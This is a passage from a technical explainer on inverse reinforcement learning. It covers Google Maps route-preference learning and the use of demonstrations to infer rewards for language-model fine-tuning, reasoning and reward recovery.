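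To test a forecast about real people, the analyst has to wait for a change or arrange one, and should write down the forecast beforehand. The courier's penalties implied that if roadworks added six minutes to route B, the courier would take route A on 68 per cent of trips. Over 20 trips, that is about 14, give or take two, compared with 6 if the courier's habits did not change, so 20 trips would be enough to tell the two forecasts apart. But a correct forecast would mainly support the penalty per minute. It would be weak evidence about school streets and no evidence about what happens when a locker opens.

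The last test needs someone who knows the work. A dispatcher who knew that the leg to the junction was much longer than the other would immediately object to costs of 5 and 9 for the two legs, even though both statistical tests above had passed. Rust used the same kind of judgement to doubt γ = 0 for the bus engines, because of the upkeep costs it implied.

Specialists are less reliable at spotting errors that look reasonable. The hand-labelled terrain maps in Ratliff and colleagues' test, for example, looked right but led to worse routes than the learned maps did. Showing specialists the choices a reward implies, including some in situations the demonstrator never faced, is probably better than asking whether its numbers look sensible. A dispatcher may have no opinion about a penalty of 1.242, but will know whether this courier would drive past the locker to take the other job.

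## Route preferences in Google Maps, from data to deployed reward

Google has used IRL to choose the routes that Google Maps recommends. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) inferred a reward from 110 million training trips on a road graph with 200 million states. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described this work as the largest published real-world application of IRL.

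### The road network as a decision problem

Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto the next segment. A given turn always leads to the same segment, and later rewards are not discounted. The trip ends at the destination, so each destination creates a slightly different problem, but the same reward applies to all of them. A policy copied from demonstrations would have to specify the right turn at every junction for every possible destination, while a reward needs only one number per turn.

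Google can calculate those numbers in advance. When someone asks for a route, an ordinary shortest-path search adds up the stored numbers and returns the route with the best total. A policy network would have to run at every step of every request, which Barnes and colleagues ruled out as too slow.

The features Barnes and colleagues list are predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit, road type and changes of road name. The travel times come from past traffic, so a driver who avoided a jam on the day may seem to have preferred a slower road. Rawat and Rust write that the trips revealed trade-offs involving hills, safety and scenery. Barnes and colleagues mention all three as things travellers weigh, but don't list them as features.

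They also considered having a program rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already proposes. The driver's actual route was often not among them, so ranking them could not have selected it.

### Filtering the trips

The trips came from people who had navigation switched on during a two-week period. Driving trips averaged 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments. A program matched the GPS records to the map, and the team removed trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length. They relied on several specialists to clean the data, each with at least five years' experience curating routing databases.

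Dropping trips with poor GPS is fairly safe, but removing loops and unusually long trips is more likely to bias the data. If every segment has a negative reward, the best route never passes the same place twice, so the model can only treat a loop as a mistake. Removing loops avoids this problem, but it also removes trips by people who were looking for a parking space or dropping off a friend. An unusually long trip might be an errand, or the driver might be going far out of their way to avoid a motorway. Removing trips by drivers who avoid motorways makes drivers seem to care more about speed than they really do.

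Barnes and colleagues accept that, even after a lot of filtering, their reward includes some values that don't reflect what travellers want.

### Random turns nearby, shortest paths beyond

To make the computation manageable, the team divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. Each region had to be at least as large as a metropolitan area so that all the reasonable routes for a trip would lie within it (Barnes, 2023, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*). The team also merged each segment with only one exit into the segment after it, and split junctions with many exits. These two changes made training 2.7 times faster and barely affected accuracy.

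Their fitting method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), does the following for each recorded trip:

1. A shortest-path program finds the best total reward from every segment to the destination, under the current reward.
2. Starting from those values, the program runs H rounds of the maximum entropy backward pass, which gives a softmax policy for the turns.
3. From each segment on the driver's route, the program follows the softmax policy for H turns, then takes the best path to the destination.
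4. It compares the result with the driver's actual next turn and adjusts the reward to make that turn more likely.

The softmax steps take much more computation than the shortest-path steps, so H determines how much computation training requires. Three earlier methods also correspond to particular settings of H. RHIP becomes maximum margin planning with H = 0, assumes Boltzmann rationality with H = 1, and becomes the maximum entropy method with no limit on H. In the earlier example of three equally good roads, two of them beyond a fork on the right, the model turns right half the time with H = 1. With H = 2, it accounts for both roads beyond the fork and turns right two-thirds of the time.

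Setting H to 10 gave the most accurate routes and made training 70 per cent faster than with the standard maximum entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many options nearby and only approximate the rest of the journey. This idea is based on accuracy differences of a few tenths of a percentage point, which are weak evidence about how people plan.

A limited horizon also avoids a failure of the maximum entropy method, which sums over every possible route, including very long ones. If each segment leads to two others, every extra segment doubles the number of routes, so the sum stays finite only if the reward for each segment is below −ln 2, or about −0.69. If rewards are closer to zero than that, long routes dominate the sum and the model's driver never reaches the destination. The team saw sudden jumps in error when rewards came close to zero, and had to choose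 starting values and learning rates carefully to avoid them.

### How much the routes improved

The main measure was the share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the driver's. Barnes and colleagues compared the inferred reward with two simpler rules. One picks the fastest route, and the other adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

| | Fastest route | Hand-tuned penalties | Inferred reward |
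| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving, worldwide | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Driving, nine test cities | 40.3% | 42.7% | 50.3% |
| Two-wheelers, test cities | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% |

For driving worldwide, the gain over hand-tuned penalties was 6.8 percentage points, or about 16 per cent in relative terms. On the paper's map of selected cities, the relative gain ranged from 3 per cent in Sydney to 43 per cent in Kyoto. For two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, the relative gain was about 24 per cent. That figure applies only to the test cities, because the team had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, although Google's announcement and Rawat and Rust both give 16 to 24 per cent as a global range.

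Barnes was especially pleased with the result for two-wheelers, arguing that factors other than time matter more to their riders, but the table only weakly supports this. Compared with the fastest route, the inferred reward gained 10.6 points for two-wheelers and 10.0 for driving in the same cities. The headline figures show a larger gain for two-wheelers mainly because the hand-tuned penalties helped drivers and slightly hurt riders.

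Exact match is a strict test, since a route that differs in one segment out of a hundred counts as a failure. A more lenient measure divides the number of segments the two routes share by the number that appear in at least one of them. For driving worldwide, this measure rose from 69.1 per cent with hand-tuned penalties to 72.1 per cent.

Google also ran live experiments with users. Barnes reports "intuitive wins" and gives an example but no measured effect. Privacy rules prevent Google from releasing the trip data, so outside researchers can't repeat the analysis.

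### The reward mattered more than the algorithm

The team tried three kinds of reward. The first was a weighted sum of features, with 3,900 weights across all regions, and the second was a small neural network with 144,000. The third gave every link in the road graph its own adjustable weight, 360 million in all. A penalty kept most of these link weights at zero, which amounts to a prior belief that most roads need no adjustment. The table shows exact matches for driving in the test cities.

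| Method | Weighted sum | Network | Weight per road | Network and weight per road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann rationality | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

Switching among the three probabilistic methods changed accuracy by less than one point in every column. Giving each road its own weight added about four points with any of the three. The margin method was the least accurate of the four, but with these weights it beat the other methods when they lacked them.

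With a weighted sum, the margin method scored 42.4 per cent for driving, no better than the hand-tuned penalties at 42.7. For two-wheelers, it scored 46.9 per cent, against 44.8 for the penalties. The three probabilistic methods, which cope better with inconsistent drivers, scored about three points higher than the margin method for driving.

RHIP beat the next best method by 0.23 points for driving (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues call both differences significant, but they set the significance threshold at 0.122 to do so. However, they scored every method on the same trips, which probably makes the test too conservative.

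Without a neural network, the weights for individual roads gave the drivers' actual routes an average log-probability of −26.7 under RHIP, compared with −3.9 for the weighted sum. This drawback matters little for a navigation app, which needs only the single best route, but forecasting traffic would also require accurate probabilities.

### The gate in Nottingham

One road in Nottingham has a large gate that is almost never closed. Because of the gate, the map listed the road as private property, and Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Many drivers ignored the detour and drove through the gate. The fitted model gave the road a large positive weight, and the recommended route changed to use it. Since the team did not allow any road's total reward to exceed zero, the weight presumably cancelled most of the penalty for private property.

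That weight corrects the map data rather than representing a preference for gates. The drivers had the same preferences as everyone else but better information than the map contained. Because the weight applies to one stretch of road, it would not help with a similar gate in Leeds, and if the owner locked the gate tomorrow, the model would keep sending drivers there until someone retrained it.

The paper's other two examples are also map problems. In Spokane, the map showed a road with flexible posts on it as drivable, and the model learned a large negative weight for it. In Syracuse, the road was occasionally closed. The team found all three examples by looking for the largest weights in each area. Tran and colleagues argue that closures and legal bans belong in the description of the environment, because a penalty, however large, leaves an impossible route available. On that view, the largest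 weights are best used as a list of places for map editors to check.

Some of the smaller weights may well reflect real preferences, such as liking a pretty road or disliking a frightening junction. The accuracy figures don't separate these preferences from map repairs, so we can't tell how much of the four-point gain came from learning what drivers want.

### What the team put in by hand

The team supplied a starting point as well as the map, features, filters and regions. They received the hand-tuned penalties as a finished formula and could not see all the features behind it. They started the weighted sums and networks within about 2 per cent of that formula and adjusted from there. The results therefore show how much IRL can add to rules that specialists had already tuned, but not how well it would do without them.

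Ruling out positive rewards for travel is also a human judgement. It means the model can represent a driver who loves a coast road only as someone who dislikes it less than other roads. Without some such limit, a loop could have a positive total reward, so driving round it forever would keep adding reward, and the usual shortest-path methods would fail.

Dividing the world into regions assumes that preferences, or at least the best weights, differ from place to place. To test this, Barnes and colleagues tried the reward learned in each of five areas in the other four. Accuracy fell in 18 of the 20 cases, and by 2.5 per cent on average over all 20. The worst drop was 9.1 per cent, for Barcelona's reward in Syracuse, yet Syracuse's reward lost only 0.2 per cent in Barcelona. Local preferences could explain some of this, but so could differences in road layout or map quality.

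The team suggests that adding human domain knowledge could make the reward more robust. They cite the Milton Keynes study, in which a network's starting costs came from a handwritten rule. Markus Wulfmeier worked on both projects.

### Trips that follow the app

Tran and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a platform helped select these routes, so the routes may not show what the population prefers. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 95 per cent of people using online navigation follow the top-ranked route. Its data come from Amap, a large Chinese map service, and the share for Google Maps may differ. The Nottingham drivers' trips were informative because those drivers did not follow the app. But if most drivers do follow it, a reward fitted to their trips partly reflects the app's old recommendations, and an exact-match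 score then gives credit for repeating them.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by having a person write the preference as a goal with limits, rather than inferring it. The goal might be the least congested route within 1.2 times the shortest time and distance, and the person has to choose the figure of 1.2. Their program uses past trips only to predict facts about a route, such as how long it will take. They report that it found better routes than earlier methods in a live test across a city.

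Other researchers still infer road costs from recorded trips but change what those costs depend on. *GTG* (2025) computes a hidden cost for each road from a learned description of it, so the costs can carry over to a city with no recorded trips, which weights tied to individual roads cannot do. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) takes up personalisation, an extension that Barnes and colleagues had proposed. Its network estimates the cost a particular driver perceives for each road on a particular trip, and a shortest-path search turns those costs into a route. It reproduced drivers' routes better than the standard models in the comparison. Many sets of costs produce the same shortest path, so the method adds a penalty that keeps the estimates close to average travel times. When the records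 don't show how much a driver dislikes a road, the estimate therefore leans towards the road's average travel time.

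## Learning rewards for language models from written demonstrations

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to give useful answers. Much of this later training uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. Fitting a model to those answers is a form of imitation, but researchers have also used the demonstrations to infer a reward.

### Writing as a sequence of choices

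A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a decision process with one part missing:

| Part | In a language model |
| --- | --- |
| State | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Dynamics | The program adds the token to the end of the text |
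| Discount factor | 1, or a little less to favour short answers |
| Reward | Unknown |

Several difficulties from earlier sections don't arise when a language model writes a single reply. The analyst knows the dynamics exactly, every outcome is certain, and the list of options is complete. A half-trained model can also write millions of practice answers without the risks of a half-trained robot. In a conversation, however, the analyst no longer knows the dynamics exactly, because the next state also depends on what the user writes back.

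The identifiability problem remains. With no discounting, the potentials cancel when rewards are summed over an answer, so only a constant for each prompt is left undetermined in the total. Under the softmax-type models, complete knowledge of how an expert writes would show how much better one whole answer is than another, but not which words made it better. Datasets often have only one answer per prompt, so the reward also has to generalise across prompts. The prompt may also leave out something the writer knew, such as how a patient looked.

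### Fine-tuning as behavioural cloning

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the demonstrated tokens more probable. It minimises:

−Σ ln π(next token | prompt and text so far), summed over the tokens in the demonstrations

This is behavioural cloning, so errors can compound as an answer gets longer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent proof that long answers need not make cloning worse if training minimises this loss exactly. However, training a neural network does not guarantee an exact minimum.

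A reward function can score answers that nobody demonstrated. A developer can use these scores to pick the highest-scoring of, say, 16 generated answers, or to train the model on its own attempts.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, the approach behind IQ-Learn. A fine-tuned model therefore contains an implicit reward for every token. The researchers measured this reward relative to a baseline and trained the model further on it, which improved its results on instruction-following tests.

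Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already written IQ-Learn as fine-tuning with an extra term. For each demonstrated token, the loss is:

−ln π(a | s) + λ (v(s) + ln π(a | s) − γv(s′))²

The expression in brackets is the implied reward, given by the formula Cao and colleagues used to study identifiability. The extra term favours values v that keep the rewards small. With λ = 0, the loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which does not determine v.

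They tested this on two families of Google models, T5 and PaLM 2. The method performed slightly better than fine-tuning and produced more varied answers. On the smallest T5 model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning and 451 for GAIL, which has to generate answers as it trains. A version of IQ-Learn that trained partly on the model's own answers performed only slightly better than one that used demonstrations alone. One reason may be that a language model cannot delete a token, so it has less opportunity than a robot to learn to recover from mistakes.

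The table gives rank correlations between the implied rewards and standard scores for the answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For IQ-Learn, a tenth of the training examples were the model's own answers.

| Task | Score | IQ-Learn | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Word overlap with a reference | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translating English to German | Phrase overlap with a reference | 0.43 | −0.05 |
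| Mathematical word problems | Correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The last column suggests that the reward implicit in a fine-tuned model can be useless unless v is fixed or replaced by a baseline. Even IQ-Learn's reward poorly predicted whether a mathematical answer was right.

### Training the reward and the model together

Other methods train a separate reward network. Zeng and colleagues give the joint objective, in which x is a prompt, y the demonstrated answer and y′ the model's own answer:

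E[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] + α × divergence of π from π₀

The reward r changes to increase this quantity, and the model π changes to reduce it. The divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, π₀. For a given reward, the best model is:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

This is the softmax rule, weighted by how likely each answer was to begin with. In practice, a program alternates between the two:

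1. Generate an answer to each prompt with the current model.
2. Adjust the reward to make ln[1/(1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))] larger, which pushes the demonstrated answer's score above the model's.
3. Improve the model by reinforcement learning on the new reward, with a penalty for moving away from π₀, and return to step 1.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, an open model already fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, the model's score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN, a simpler method that uses the model's own probabilities instead of a reward network, reached 6.16 and then fell to 3.29.

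### Answers that are helpful and harmless

In an earlier experiment, Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, trained a single reward and used it to choose among answers from a fine-tuned model. They did not alternate between training the reward and training the language model because that is unstable and takes a lot of computation. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, about 25,600 for a test of harmlessness and 42,700 for a test of helpfulness. The models were small even for the time: GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness.

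GPT-4 also judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the answers chosen by the inferred reward.

| Test | Compared with | Win | Tie | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | Fine-tuning alone | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Harmless | Answers chosen by a reward from human comparisons | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Helpful | Fine-tuning alone | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Helpful | Answers chosen by a reward from human comparisons | 32% | 30% | 38% |

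The inferred reward did about as well overall as one based on human comparisons. But a judge that also wrote the demonstrations may favour answers that resemble its own.

### Style instead of substance

A reward trained to separate human answers from a model's may reflect who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. Suppose the courier writes 20 notes to customers, all beginning with "Hi" and saying where the parcel is. A model writes 20 notes that never begin with "Hi", and 16 of them say where the parcel is. The greeting identifies the author every time, while mention of the parcel's location does so only 60 per cent of the time. The reward would therefore score notes higher for saying "Hi", although the customer needs the location.

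Sun and van der Schaar reduced this problem by leaving the demonstrations out of the reward's training data. They used answers from the fine-tuned model as good examples and answers from the same model before fine-tuning as bad ones. This worked better than comparing GPT-4's answers with the model's, but the method cannot remove a habit the model picked up from GPT-4 during fine-tuning.

Wiliński and colleagues' reward uses eight named properties, so they could see a shortcut in the fitted weights, which favoured longer answers. Their demonstrations, written by GPT-5.1, averaged 532 tokens. When they trained a fine-tuned model on a fixed reward, its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. When they refitted the reward as the model changed, the average stayed near 648. The table shows how often another language model preferred each version's answers to those of the original model, excluding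 ties.

| Training after fine-tuning | Length is a feature | Length left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reward | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Reward refitted during training | 85.8% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone scored 79.0 per cent. Someone who had noticed the length problem could have fixed most of it by deleting one feature.

With a different model, Gemma 3, the method raised the score from 50.1 per cent for fine-tuning alone to 61.8 per cent. A simpler reward, the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, reached 75.9 per cent. Anyone could have written that rule without demonstrations, so the demonstrations added nothing useful here.

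### Rewards for reasoning

In 2025, two groups inferred rewards from experts' solutions to problems. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trained one language model both to answer questions and to act as a critic. The critic compares an expert's answer with the model's and tries to pick the expert's, or declares a tie. When the critic instead judged one answer at a time, it ended up guessing as the model improved, which made training unstable.

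On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, the method beat others trained without an automatic checker by 13.7 percentage points and nearly matched training with one. It gained 8.2 points on harder mathematics. For poetry, where no checker exists, GPT-5 was the judge, and the method's win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher than the other methods'.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) adapted AIRL to written reasoning in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly after fine-tuning and after training on an inferred reward that gives one score per solution.

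| Questions and authors of the solutions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics, people | 70.1 → 85.8 | 66.6 → 80.6 | 76.6 → 90.4 |
| Mixed academic subjects, language models | 48.1 → 48.5 | 47.2 → 43.3 | 53.9 → 55.6 |
| Medicine, language models with checks by doctors | 65.4 → 67.1 | 79.5 → 77.6 | 67.4 → 68.9 |

The gains in mathematics are large, but those in the other two rows are within the margins of error.

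To make the reward less likely to depend on style, Fanconi and colleagues counted the model's own solutions as good examples if they reached the expert's final answer. They also put errors into some expert solutions and used the altered versions as bad examples. The method needs no separate checker, but comparing final answers is a simple automatic check that would be much harder to apply to an essay.

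The same rewards improved the choice among 16 solutions in 26 of 27 tests. They could also help locate mistakes. The researchers planted one error in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in a reward that scored every token. With Llama, the drop came within one token of the error 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. Real mistakes may be harder to find, since the reward was trained on planted errors.

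### Recovering the reward from a trained model

Someone who wants to know what a finished model was trained to do can treat its answers as demonstrations. If training reached the best model for its reward, the formula for π above can be turned round:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = α ( ln[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] − ln[π(y′ | x)/π₀(y′ | x)] )

Suppose a polite answer and a curt one were equally likely before training, and the polite one is nine times as likely afterwards. Then the polite answer's reward was higher by α ln 9, or about 2.2α. This calculation requires the model from before training, and it gives the size of the difference only if α is known.

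Zeng and colleagues applied this formula to a model trained directly on pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4. The recovered reward picked the better answer in 51.2 per cent of pairs on a standard test, barely more than chance. A separate reward network trained on the same rankings scored 71.2 per cent. The test measures whether a reward predicts good judgements, which differs slightly from whether it matches the original training goal.

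Wiliński and colleagues describe another attempt, from 2024, by Joselowitz and colleagues, who applied a maximum margin method to models already trained on human feedback. Their reward network computed a score from a model's internal activations, and they tested the recovered rewards by using them for further training. Passing such a test would show that a reward is useful, but other rewards could produce the same behaviour. A goal that affects only rare prompts might also not show up in the answers examined.

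### Current practice and the need for specialists

Inferring rewards from demonstrations is still mainly a research method. Zeng and colleagues describe the standard sequence as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning on a reward fitted to human comparisons. Cai and colleagues say the standard method for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

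| Source of the reward | What people supply | A typical problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | Complete answers | The reward recognises the author's style |
| Comparisons | Choices between answers | People disagree |
| Automatic checks | Problems with known solutions, or tests for code | Most tasks have no reliable check |

When people disagree, there may be no single reward that matches the majority's preferences. Even if three people each have consistent preferences, a majority can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Automatic checks can also miss problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained only on such checks, mixed languages in its answers, so its developers added demonstrations and comparisons when they trained its successor.

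The cost of expert demonstrations depends on whether specialists have already written them. In 2024, Sun and van der Schaar recommended demonstrations partly because comparisons are expensive to collect. In their 2025 survey, they wrote that asking users for ideal answers at scale is prohibitively expensive, and that people find it easier to choose between two answers. A hospital may already have thousands of written diagnoses, though privacy rules apply to them. A company that wants examples of good legal advice may have to pay lawyers to write them. Comparisons would cost less per answer, but they would still need lawyers, because a client may prefer a confident letter that gets the law wrong.
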